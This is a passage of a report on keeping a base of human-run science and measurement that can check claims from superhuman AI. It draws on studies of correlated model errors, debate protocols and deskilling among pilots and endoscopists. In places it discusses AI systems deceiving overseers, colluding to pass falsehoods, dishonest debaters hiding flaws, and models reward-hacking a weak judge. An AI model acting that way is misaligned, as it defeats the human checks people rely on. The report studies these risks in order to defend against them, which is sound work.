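# Keeping a human-operable base of science and measurement alongside superhuman AI

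## What is a human-operable base, and what would it be for?

A human-operable base of science and measurement consists of the people, instruments, procedures and records that can test a claim without any AI system taking part. Interest in such a base comes from the possibility, which many researchers now take seriously, that AI systems may do most science and run most instruments. People might then learn about the world, and about the AI systems themselves, only from what those systems report.

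That prospect is already close in parts of mathematics. AI systems now solve open problems that specialists had failed to solve. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) recounts that in October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science that an internal model had produced. Many of the results came with proofs that an ordinary computer program can check step by step.

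Suppose an AI system more capable than any person reports that a new drug is safe at a certain dose, or that a data centre has kept to an agreed limit on training new models. AI systems designed the test, ran the sensors, cleaned the readings and wrote the analysis. A sceptic who asks for the raw data receives a file that AI assembled, and a second laboratory that repeats the work uses its own AI. Nobody has evidence that didn't come through AI, so nobody can tell whether the report is true, mistaken or deceptive.

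### Depending on experts and depending on AI

Believing things on another's word is ordinary and often reasonable. The philosopher Hardwig (1985) explains why in *Epistemic Dependence*, which is about people who must rely on another's word because they cannot gather or assess the evidence themselves. In one example, an authority on cancer research says that the drug laetrile does not cure cancer. The listener has seen none of the studies, but has good reasons to believe that the researcher has good reasons for the claim. The listener's reasons concern the researcher's training and inquiry and are not evidence about laetrile, and the case against the drug grows no stronger when one more person hears of it. Experts can vouch for other experts in a long chain, but the chain must end with someone who has the evidence.

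Hardwig's layman has not done the expert's inquiry and could not do it. He cannot judge the merits of the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. Scientists are in much the same position with one another. Hardwig describes a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team then measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 it wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced. Hardwig still counts the result as knowledge, though perhaps only the group as a whole has it. Peers are less vulnerable to bad faith than a layman is, because they can test an argument on its merits and will discover any cheating.

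Scientists have long relied on instruments they do not understand. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, explains this as trust in people. Someone who crosses a bridge trusts the engineers, and someone who uses an unfamiliar instrument trusts its designers, who do understand it. Users of many machine-learned systems cannot rely on the developers' understanding in this way, because the developers cannot follow the computation either. Koskinen's example is a small printed patch of jumbled colour that makes image classifiers report a toaster, whatever else is in the picture. Its designers could show that it worked but could not fully explain why. Human experts also show signs when they are wrong, such as hesitating, contradicting themselves or departing from the methods of their field. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, points out that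 AI systems show few such signs.

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, disagrees with Koskinen, using the protein-structure model AlphaFold2 as a counterexample. Ortmann argues that nobody needs to understand such a system as long as researchers have established its reliability by experiment and those researchers deserve trust. This describes well how scientists use AlphaFold2, and it weakens the claim that opacity alone makes reliance irrational. But it still relies on people to compare the predictions with structures measured in some other way. If AI systems come to make those measurements and score the comparison as well, Ortmann's own condition fails. A good record of predicting protein structures is also weak evidence that a system reports accurately on its own conduct. Both sides of the dispute therefore need people who can obtain some evidence without AI.

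Ted Chiang's *Catching crumbs from the table* (2000), a one-page story in *Nature*, depicts what happens when they cannot. It takes the form of an editorial written 25 years after anyone last submitted original research to the journal. The superior minds in the story are genetically altered humans, "metahumans", who share findings by a direct neural link. Ordinary scientists now interpret metahuman work by deciphering translated papers, taking devices apart to find the principles behind them, and studying a particle collider from a distance by its stream of neutrinos. The portable detector they use is another metahuman device, and they do not know how it works. They can still test some things, since experiments have confirmed one decipherment of decade-old work in genetics. The editorial is cheerful and ends by recalling that ordinary humans invented the technology that made metahumans possible.

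In *The Legibility Problem*, Carter (2026) expects real science to make a similar turn, from creation to excavation, once AI systems form research communities with their own concepts. Carter cites chess as a precedent, since players trust engines whose best moves they cannot explain. But chess has fixed rules and a clear result, so anyone who doubts a move can always play the game out. People can check a claim about a drug or a distant machine only if someone has kept the means to test it.

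### Four parts

Those means have four parts, and a base that lacks one of them may be unable to use the rest.

The people who operate the base must be able to do the work and trust their own results. Hardwig quotes a passage by Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch about a layman given free use of an observatory, who would probably break the instruments. If he managed to make an observation that contradicted established science, he would rightly conclude that he had made a mistake. An unpractised checker facing an AI system with an excellent record would reason the same way, so the check would never overturn anything. Part of what the checker needs is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and contact with others who have it, and which nobody has fully written down. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that people need this knowledge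 most when an AI system proposes something unexpected, and that if research tasks were handed over wholesale, new people would eventually stop acquiring it.

People must be able to run, repair and calibrate the instruments without AI, and Chiang's neutrino detector meets none of these requirements. Procedures are the written methods and repeatable experiments that let a second team get the same reading as the first, along with rules for choosing what to test.

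People check new claims against records such as reference data, earlier measurements and the published literature. Errors in these records can go unnoticed. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, foresee AI "archivists" that continually reorganise stores of knowledge and so affect what people can still find and read. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, propose "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that people have vetted and that libraries, universities and heritage bodies would maintain. A bad record can also cause what engineers call a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several supposedly separate checks fail together. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, give the example of a human reviewer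 and a second AI model that both rely on the same incorrect reference material.

### Three grades of independence

Even a test that excludes AI may use equipment that AI has worked on to some extent. This report distinguishes three grades of AI involvement, as a working division rather than an accepted standard.

In an AI-free check, people carry out a test using ordinary computers and software, without any machine-learned model. For example, a chemist might weigh a sample, run it through a spectrometer and fit the curve with conventional statistics. This is enough if the concern is that a model has misread the data. It is less reassuring if an AI system wrote the statistics package or the spectrometer's code, because a fault there, accidental or planted, would affect the chemist's results even with no model running.

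For an inspected check, people must also have written the software or read it closely enough to vouch for it. The nearest precedent is the proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published the proof in 1977, using a computer to check more cases than any person could. Mathematicians argued over whether it counted as a proof. According to Heidari and Mohseni, they came to accept it partly because people had designed the overall strategy and could understand both it and the program that checked the cases. People can read only so much code, which limits how large the software for an inspected check can be.

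A computer-free check uses no digital computer, only tools and methods such as balances, thermometers, chemical reagents, photographic film and arithmetic on paper. It is slow and too coarse to test many modern claims, but it avoids every fault that could hide in software or a chip, and it would still work if computers failed.

### Three purposes

People could want a human-operable base to catch false claims, to discourage them, or to carry on if AI became unavailable. A base adequate for one of these purposes may be useless for another.

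To catch a false claim, checkers need expertise specific to that claim, an instrument sensitive enough to show the error, and enough time to finish before someone acts on the claim. Gan and Gan call the human share of this "verification capacity", which they define as the ability to detect a specified error without the automated checker. They assess it for a named task and count false alarms as well as misses, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. The number of experts in a country is a poor measure of verification capacity by this definition, because a country might have thousands of chemists and nobody able to test a particular claim about a chip.

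Discouraging false claims can take far fewer checks. If people check a small random sample and the reporting system cannot predict which claims they will pick, a policy of lying becomes risky even though most lies would pass. Checkers who redo two claims in every hundred have at best a 2 percent chance of catching any single lie, so sampling works against habitual lying but hardly at all against one decisive lie. It does not prevent sincere errors, and it works only if someone stands to lose from being caught. Heidari and Mohseni observe that present AI systems stake no reputation on their claims and that a scientific community cannot sanction them as it sanctions its members, although it can hold their developers to account. For now, then, the checks deter the companies and governments behind the systems. Whether they would also deter a system with aims of its own depends on those aims and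 on what the system expects people to do.

Carrying on is the most demanding of the three. Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly, and say that a world relying on it could not continue if it were withdrawn. People would then have to produce measurements and analyses as well as check them, in volume and from the first day. Plans for this are easier to write than to keep workable. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a framework for firms that depend on AI, calls a fallback "fictional" if the firm has let the manual process behind it decay. Switching the AI off does not restore that process, because skilled staff, tacit knowledge and confidence in human judgment do not return by themselves, as *AI Debris* (2026) argues.

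Gan and Gan conclude that a promise to retrain people does not count as a reserve of human capability, and they calculate how large the reserve must be. Let *K* be the human capability a task requires, *q* the share that survives each period without practice, and *L* the number of periods before new training takes effect. An organisation that loses its AI checker with no trainees already on the way must start with at least *K* / *q*<sup>*L*−1</sup>. If a tenth of capability fades each period and training takes effect after four periods, that is 1 / 0.9³, or 1.372 times the requirement. An organisation that starts with exactly enough will have 73 percent of what it needs by the fourth decision.

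Their model also gives a reason to expect reserves to shrink as AI improves. While a good automated checker is working, an extra unit of human skill catches few extra errors, so an organisation that minimises its costs buys less skill. In a simulation, replacing the least informative checker with the most informative one raises detection from 86.8 to 99.3 percent while the checker works. At the moment the checker fails, staff who had the better one catch 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75.0 percent for staff who had the worse one. The gap narrows to 6 percentage points after ten periods of rebuilding. These figures depend on chosen parameters, and nobody has observed them in a real organisation. The result also assumes that human skill and the checker largely substitute for each other, which is untrue of some tools. It is still worrying, because the simulated organisation lets its reserve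 shrink even though it foresees the loss of skill and bears the full cost of its errors. This suggests that ordinary incentives will not maintain a base of this kind unless someone requires it.

### The present case for keeping human expertise

In *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Koberda (2026) says experts provide "epistemic redundancy", meaning that they let a society question the judgments of machines and overrule them if necessary. Koberda notes that almost anyone can get an AI system to produce a sophisticated argument, but finding a subtle mistake in it may take years of training. This expertise develops through something like apprenticeship, and each generation has to reproduce it deliberately. Universities already do this, at great expense, and Koberda thinks it reckless to dismantle them in the hope of rebuilding the same culture later.

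Heidari, a computer scientist, and Mohseni, a philosopher, ask what exactly a community should keep, and divide human understanding into three dimensions. Comprehension is the ability to explain a claim, its assumptions, its methods and its limits. Critical assessment is the ability to challenge a claim and, when necessary, reject it. Capability retention means that the community can go on exercising the skills it needs without depending wholly on a particular AI system. They think people will often still manage comprehension, and that heavy reliance on AI will wear away critical assessment and capability retention first. Those are the dimensions that matter most to a base, since catching a false claim draws on critical assessment and carrying on draws on retained capability. Comprehension matters less than one might expect: a technician can show that an alloy melts at the wrong temperature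 without following the theory that predicted otherwise. (Heidari and Mohseni accordingly separate findings that people have verified from findings that they understand.)

One objection is that people have always been losing understanding, and science has survived. Few physicists, for example, can derive the results their instruments depend on. Heidari and Mohseni answer that the knowledge used to pass to other people, such as toolmakers and specialists, whereas AI can take over a task and leave no human who has it. AI can also take over the criticism through which people would have noticed errors. A harder objection is that if AI could cure a disease years sooner, more people would die under a rule that humans must lead the research. Heidari and Mohseni reply that society may use a treatment before anyone understands it, as it used general anaesthesia for more than a century, but they concede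 that effort spent on understanding is not available for new discoveries. Part of this objection doesn't apply to a human-operable base, because people can maintain it alongside AI research without delaying that research. It still takes money and able people from other work.

Heidari and Mohseni value understanding partly for its own sake and partly because a society cannot govern itself without it, but the case for a base needs only their third reason. Even if AI is more accurate than human researchers, as they assume, its accuracy so far does not guarantee that it will be accurate in new domains or that it pursues human ends. Confirming either requires a check that does not rest wholly on the systems being examined, though whether a different AI system could provide that check is a separate dispute. They allow that this reason would carry less weight if researchers learned to give AI the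 right aims and could verify that they had. However, that verification is itself among the claims people would most want to test without AI.

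## Why not let other AI systems do the checking?

The obvious way to check an AI system that outperforms every human expert is to use another AI system. Developers already have models grade the work of other models. If these checkers are good enough, a human-operable base adds expense but little benefit.

### The case for AI checkers

AI checkers are fast and cheap, they have read far more than any reviewer, and there may be too many claims to check without them. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, Ma (2026) argues that the work of producing a plausible paper used to keep many bad papers out of science, and that AI has removed this work without making papers much easier to check. For many claims, the realistic alternative to an AI check is therefore no check. Ma doubts that better AI alone will solve the problem, since paper mills can keep using unreliable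 systems and each paper still needs its own check. But that is a reason to lower the cost of checking, which favours AI checkers because people are the most expensive.

AI systems already check papers respectably well. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. All three AI reviewers matched or beat the lowest-rated human reviewer on every measure, but their comments were correct less often than the top-rated human's, by 6 to 10 percentage points. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), the best single model caught 71.6 percent of the errors that researchers had planted in papers, and all the models together caught 83.3 percent.

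A weak human check might add only noise. Suppose 100 of 10,000 claims are false, and an AI checker catches 95 of them without raising a false alarm. A person then checks the rest, catching 70 percent of errors but wrongly doubting a tenth of the true claims. They will find three or four of the remaining five errors and raise 990 false alarms. Unless somebody can settle the disputed claims, it makes sense to ignore any given objection from this person.

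Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, asked 416 people to judge 3,957 items, in tasks that included spotting unsafe plans and deceptive answers. Committees of three people were right 62.5 percent of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3 percent of the time. Picking the right answer whenever either source had it would have raised accuracy to 78 percent. But across 260 configurations for combining the two sources, even the best rule for each averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better source alone. People got some items right that the model got wrong, but none of the rules reliably identified when to trust them.

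### What independence is worth

Human checkers can still be useful if they catch errors that AI checkers miss. A second check matters only when the first has failed, so its value depends on how well it catches the errors the first one missed. It adds no protection against a common-cause failure, which defeats both checks at once.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) explains how this can happen in software. An AI agent misreads its instructions, writes a program to match, and then writes tests based on the same misreading, so the program passes. A second agent may repeat the mistake if it reads the first one's notes, or if the same training leads it to the same interpretation. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) reports a real case from software that processes a satellite catalogue. Two supposedly separate verification routes imported the same set of definitions, and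 the check that compared them failed. Further safeguards then missed a second error. This single incident doesn't show how common such failures are.

A worked example gives a sense of the stakes. Two AI checkers each miss 5 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. Now suppose that half of each checker's misses have a common cause. Both checkers miss that 2.5 percent of errors every time, and they also miss a few others by coincidence, which brings the total to about 2.6 percent. About ten times as many errors get past both checkers as their separate records suggested. In general, if each checker misses a share *m* of errors, and a share *s* of those misses has a common cause, then both miss

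*ms* + (*m*(1 − *s*))² / (1 − *ms*).

If the second AI is replaced with a person who misses 30 percent of errors, independently of the first AI, both checkers miss 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5 percent, of errors. The person helps more than the second AI did, despite being a much worse checker. But if the two AI checkers share only a fifth of their misses, both miss about 1.2 percent of errors, and the second AI is the better choice. The two options break even when the AI checkers share about 27 percent of their misses.

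This assumes that the person's misses are independent of the AI's. But some errors are hard for everyone to see, so a person who misses 30 percent of all errors may miss far more of those that an AI has already missed. If the person misses more than 51 percent of those, they are a worse check than the second AI, even when the AI checkers share half of their misses.

The example also covers only honest mistakes. If two AI systems both had reason to let a falsehood through, they would pass it, no matter how good their records were on ordinary errors.

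### How far the errors of language models coincide

Different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against the 33 percent expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another set of 12,032 questions, the figure was 42 percent, against 13 percent by chance. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers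 allowed for accuracy.

Some of this overlap may come from the tests. A tempting wrong option attracts people as well as models, and a mistake in the answer key can make good models agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and corrected for how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted other models. They scored shared failure on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The pairs with the most similar writing patterns scored 0.167, and the least similar pairs scored 0.086. Choosing dissimilar models therefore seems to remove about half of the shared failure above chance, though nobody has yet shown that a panel chosen this way performs better.

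For a panel of checkers, the useful quantity is the number of independent votes that it is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated this as

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *k* is the number of models and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families judged, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the first implied or contradicted the second. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, however, and on an ambiguous sentence that may be only the commoner reading.

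The overlap also varies by subject. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. In medicine, *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven AI systems 32 difficult patient cases, and all seven failed 11 of them. On one hip X-ray, every system missed the same second fracture.

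Mathematics and science look better for AI checkers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were never unanimously wrong on 530 mathematics problems, and were unanimously wrong on only 6 of 198 hard science questions. One of those six is barely an error, since the models gave an energy per mole where the answer key wanted the same quantity per gram. (Mathematics also has proof checkers, ordinary programs that test every step of a formal proof, so it depends less on anyone's vote.)

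In the worked example, AI checkers that share half of their misses have a correlation of about 0.49, and the break-even point with an independent person is about 0.26. Kohli's average of 0.39 lies between the two. Shi and colleagues measured 0.60 between Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini. These models were wrong on about a third of the items, and the correlation may differ for checkers that miss only one error in twenty. Still, the measurements give little support for multiplying the error rates of two AI checkers.

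### Are people more independent?

People do overlap less with models than models do with one another. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested how well people and four models could recognise synthetic legal evidence in 999 images. The models' results correlated with one another at 0.66 to 0.84, but people's results correlated with any model's at only 0.26 to 0.34. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between human and model errors, compared with 0.60 between models. Kohli estimates that a panel of people is worth four to six independent votes, but the method draws simulated annotators at random from pooled answers, which builds in much of the independence it is supposed to measure.

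A weak checker's errors need to be almost uncorrelated with the first AI's, and none of the measured correlations is near zero. In the worked example, the person who misses 30 percent of errors loses the advantage over the second AI once the correlation between their errors and the first AI's reaches about 0.11. In forecasting, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that human and AI errors were positively correlated, quite strongly in one set of questions, and that prompting the models to reason differently did not reliably change this. The result closest to independence comes from *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), in which a pair of models and a panel of 48 experts assessed 89 pitches in management research. Both were wrong on 20 pitches, close to the 19 expected if their errors were independent. But the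 experts' accuracy was poor, with 52 of the 89 pitches assessed wrongly.

Help from AI reduces whatever independence people have. When Shi and colleagues showed raters three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, the share of cases the model got wrong but human committees got right fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a manager who watched only that figure would have missed the fall. There was a similar fall when Gemini split up the task and filled in most of the parts. The researchers caution that these comparisons do not establish cause, but the results suggest that a person who works from an AI system's summary is closer to a second AI checker than to an independent one, even before any loss of skill through disuse.

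In all of these studies, people and models judged the same questions or the same material. With a human-operable base, people would take their own measurements. A chemist who melts a sample or an inspector who reads a meter can make mistakes, but persuasive writing in the AI system's report doesn't change the instrument's reading. Human judgment alone supplies only some of the independence that a base can offer, so much of it would have to come from separate evidence.

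### Debate before a human judge

Another proposal has AI do most of the work but leaves the decision to a person. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed that two AI systems argue over a question in short turns and a human judge decide which gave the most true and useful information. Each system wins by exposing the other's errors. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to refute, so that honesty becomes the winning strategy and the judge can settle questions too hard to answer alone.

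The judge does not need to understand the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this matters because an AI system's reasoning, spelled out in steps a person could follow, might be too long for even the AI to write. The debaters therefore break the question into smaller ones and follow a single disputed line of argument until they reach a point that a person can decide. The judge must be able to decide that point correctly and to recognise a flaw when one side points to it. This may be easy if the point is a sum or a quotation. But to decide whether a certain alloy melts at a certain temperature, the judge needs a measurement, and using one supplied by the debaters would mean relying on AI again.

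Debate also has a known weakness. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reports from trials with human debaters and judges that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. For example, to defend a false claim that some enormous number is prime, the dishonest debater can divide the possible factors into many ranges and assert that each range contains none. Perhaps only one of these assertions is false, and neither debater may be able to find it. The honest debater can say that there must be a mistake but cannot show the judge where it is. The judge cannot simply reject every such argument, because some long arguments in which nobody can find a flaw are correct.

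Barnes and Christiano had no fix for this problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes that the second debater estimate how likely each part is to be true, so it no longer has to find the false one. The paper's result is a mathematical one about debates of a particular form, and it does not show that people could use the method to judge real scientific disputes.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the newest large experiment with human judges, found a modest benefit from debate. The experiment asked 507 non-experts to choose between two statements about little-known developments in science and technology. By design, about half of each group started with a false belief about the topic. Participants in the debate condition then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and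 chose again, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for an assigned side, which was false half of the time. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, gave the best results, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

Those are real gains, but guessing would score 50 percent, and a judge who is right 58 percent of the time is not reliable enough to decide whether a drug should be accepted. The AI judges in the same study often started at around 85 percent, although the comparison is unfair to the people, because the researchers had selected half of them for being misinformed. Debate raised the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, to 90.4 percent and seemed to lower that of another. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, also found that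 AI judges were more accurate than people after a debate, at 78.5 percent compared with 70.1 percent.

Judges can also be manipulated. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. They found that tactics such as jargon and fallacies moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

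A tougher comparison for debate is with an AI adviser that is free to give its own answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that none of the oversight methods it tested did better than letting human judges consult a leading model in this way. The experiment by Carro and colleagues does not overturn that finding, because its adviser had to defend an assigned side. Debate is therefore most useful when there is reason to suspect that the adviser is not being honest. A base is meant for that situation, which is also the hardest to reproduce in an experiment.

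Debate may be more useful for training AI than for checking finished claims. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without debate, the model learned to get wrong answers past the judge. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. In early trials, however, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers had to impose a word limit. They could measure the judge's accuracy because they already had the right answers. People overseeing research on open questions would have no such answers unless they obtained some themselves. The gap in ability also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which debate did best among four oversight games,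 but all four succeeded less often as the system being overseen grew stronger.

### Is a good record enough?

Some philosophers would call this search for independent checks too demanding. Ortmann holds that people may rely on an opaque system once trustworthy researchers have established its reliability. A stronger view, which Lange calls AI preemptionism, is that a person who knows that a system is right more often than they are should adopt its answers and set their own reasons aside, because mixing the two would only lower their accuracy. If the system is right 99 times in 100 and the person 70 times, the person will usually be the one who is wrong when they disagree.

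This is hard to fault as advice about what to believe on a given occasion, but Lange rejects it as a general policy. Lange proposes that people defer by default but hold back in four situations: when the claim lies outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable, when there are signs of systematic error, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, and when the person has evidence that the system probably did not take into account. Someone has to be able to notice each of these situations. Lange allows the disagreeing authority to be another AI system, but if the leading systems share their errors, they will tend to agree when a warning is most needed.

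Heidari and Mohseni answer Ortmann that reliability may be enough for knowledge but not for understanding, which they regard as an aim of science in its own right. That reply does not help someone who only wants to know whether a drug is safe. A better reply for them is that people have to measure reliability against answers the system did not supply, as with AlphaFold2. If people check 300 randomly chosen claims and find no errors, they can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent. This holds only for claims like those in the sample, and only if the system could not predict which ones people would check.

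The reliability view therefore also requires human checks, though far fewer than one per claim. AI checkers could do most of the checking while people tested the checkers, for instance by planting known errors and counting how many were caught. People would still need to be able to judge those test cases without asking an AI system.

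## How quickly do experts lose skill when machines do the work?

People's ability to judge cases without AI may fade once AI does most of the work. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through disuse, while never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work during training. Deskilling could weaken a human-operable base while its present experts are still working, and never-skilling could leave nobody to replace them. Most of the evidence on both comes from aviation, medicine and education.

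### Bainbridge's argument

Psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of the problem. It considers the people who run automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers often regard these operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operators keep the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, and they must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

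Taking over from an automatic controller requires practice. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly and in few steps, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching the controller may be a novice again. After taking over, they may not be able to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Operators also take over mainly when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than ordinary running.

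Knowledge fades too. People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge expects people to remember little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to step in suddenly lacks that knowledge.

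Experiments on vigilance found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

When a computer makes decisions faster and from more information than a person can handle, even an alert operator cannot check them in real time. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why anyone should prefer the operator's opinion. Bainbridge calls the operator's task impossible, and people face the same difficulty with an AI system that outperforms every expert.

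Finally, Bainbridge worried about the next generation of operators. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of the early 1980s, and Bainbridge feared that the plants were "riding on their skills". Their successors would never have run a plant by hand. Operators get the least practice when a system is very reliable, so Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in human training.

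*Ironies of Automation* is a short review with no experiment of its own, and much of it concerns emergencies that last seconds or minutes. A chemist who doubts an AI system's claim about an alloy can take a week to check it, so the half-hour limit on attention matters less for a human-operable science base than for a control room. Bainbridge concludes that people who are not under time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. Her points about unused knowledge and untrained successors still apply fully to the chemist.

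### Pilots

In a flight simulator, researchers can safely switch off the automation and score how the pilot flies. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment, done before the modern automated cockpit, in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of the remaining steps, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations. Flying regulations reflect this difference. Pilots who have not flown for almost two years may still fly by sight without passengers, but the limit for flying on instruments is six months.

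Casner and colleagues asked whether automation could cause a similar loss in people who still do the job regularly. They tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator at a NASA research centre. The pilots' handling skills held up fairly well. During the arrival part of the flight, they missed 8 percent of their speed targets with the autopilot on and 15 percent when flying entirely by hand, a difference that could be due to chance. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised flying entirely by hand.

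The pilots had more trouble when they had to navigate without the flight computer. Nearly all of them could still tune the older radio equipment and fly to a beacon, but many lost track of what came next. Four failed to set the final course printed on their chart, three went below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot finished without a navigation error.

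Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail without the usual warnings. When an altimeter went wrong, every pilot noticed a problem, but five did not compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings went wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling readings did no better than the rest. This is a bad sign for a human-operable base, because checking a claim is largely a matter of diagnosis, such as working out which of two conflicting readings is wrong.

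The study was small, its pilots were volunteers, and nobody had measured how well they navigated earlier in their careers, so it shows that their skills were weak but doesn't prove that they had declined. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more errors, which Casner and colleagues take as a sign that pilots keep their skills by following what the automation does. But wandering attention may have caused the errors directly.

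Other studies suggest that manual flying skill erodes too. Haslbeck and Hoermann, in *Flying the Needles* (2016), had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few flights a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience or time since flight school.

An earlier experiment, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The captains averaged about 15,000 flying hours but only 3.4 landings in the past month, while the first officers averaged about 3,400 hours and 16.6 landings. Seven of the captains strayed outside the limits that apply in a licensing test, compared with two of the first officers. The captains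 were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft. Age is a less likely explanation for the 2016 result, because that study included captains and first officers from both kinds of service.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as straying by more than 300 feet. Haslbeck and Kirchner's team measured small deviations from the ideal path and avoided volunteers, who they believed tend to be the better pilots. Handling skill probably becomes less precise well before it fails, and a few landings a month don't seem to be enough to keep it precise, even for someone with decades of experience.

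### Two studies of colonoscopy

The best-known evidence that AI itself causes deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems that mark suspicious spots on the screen have raised this share in many randomised trials.

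Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. After that, the date determined whether an examination used AI. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. At face value, this means that in about one patient in 17, the doctors found no adenoma when they would have found one before.

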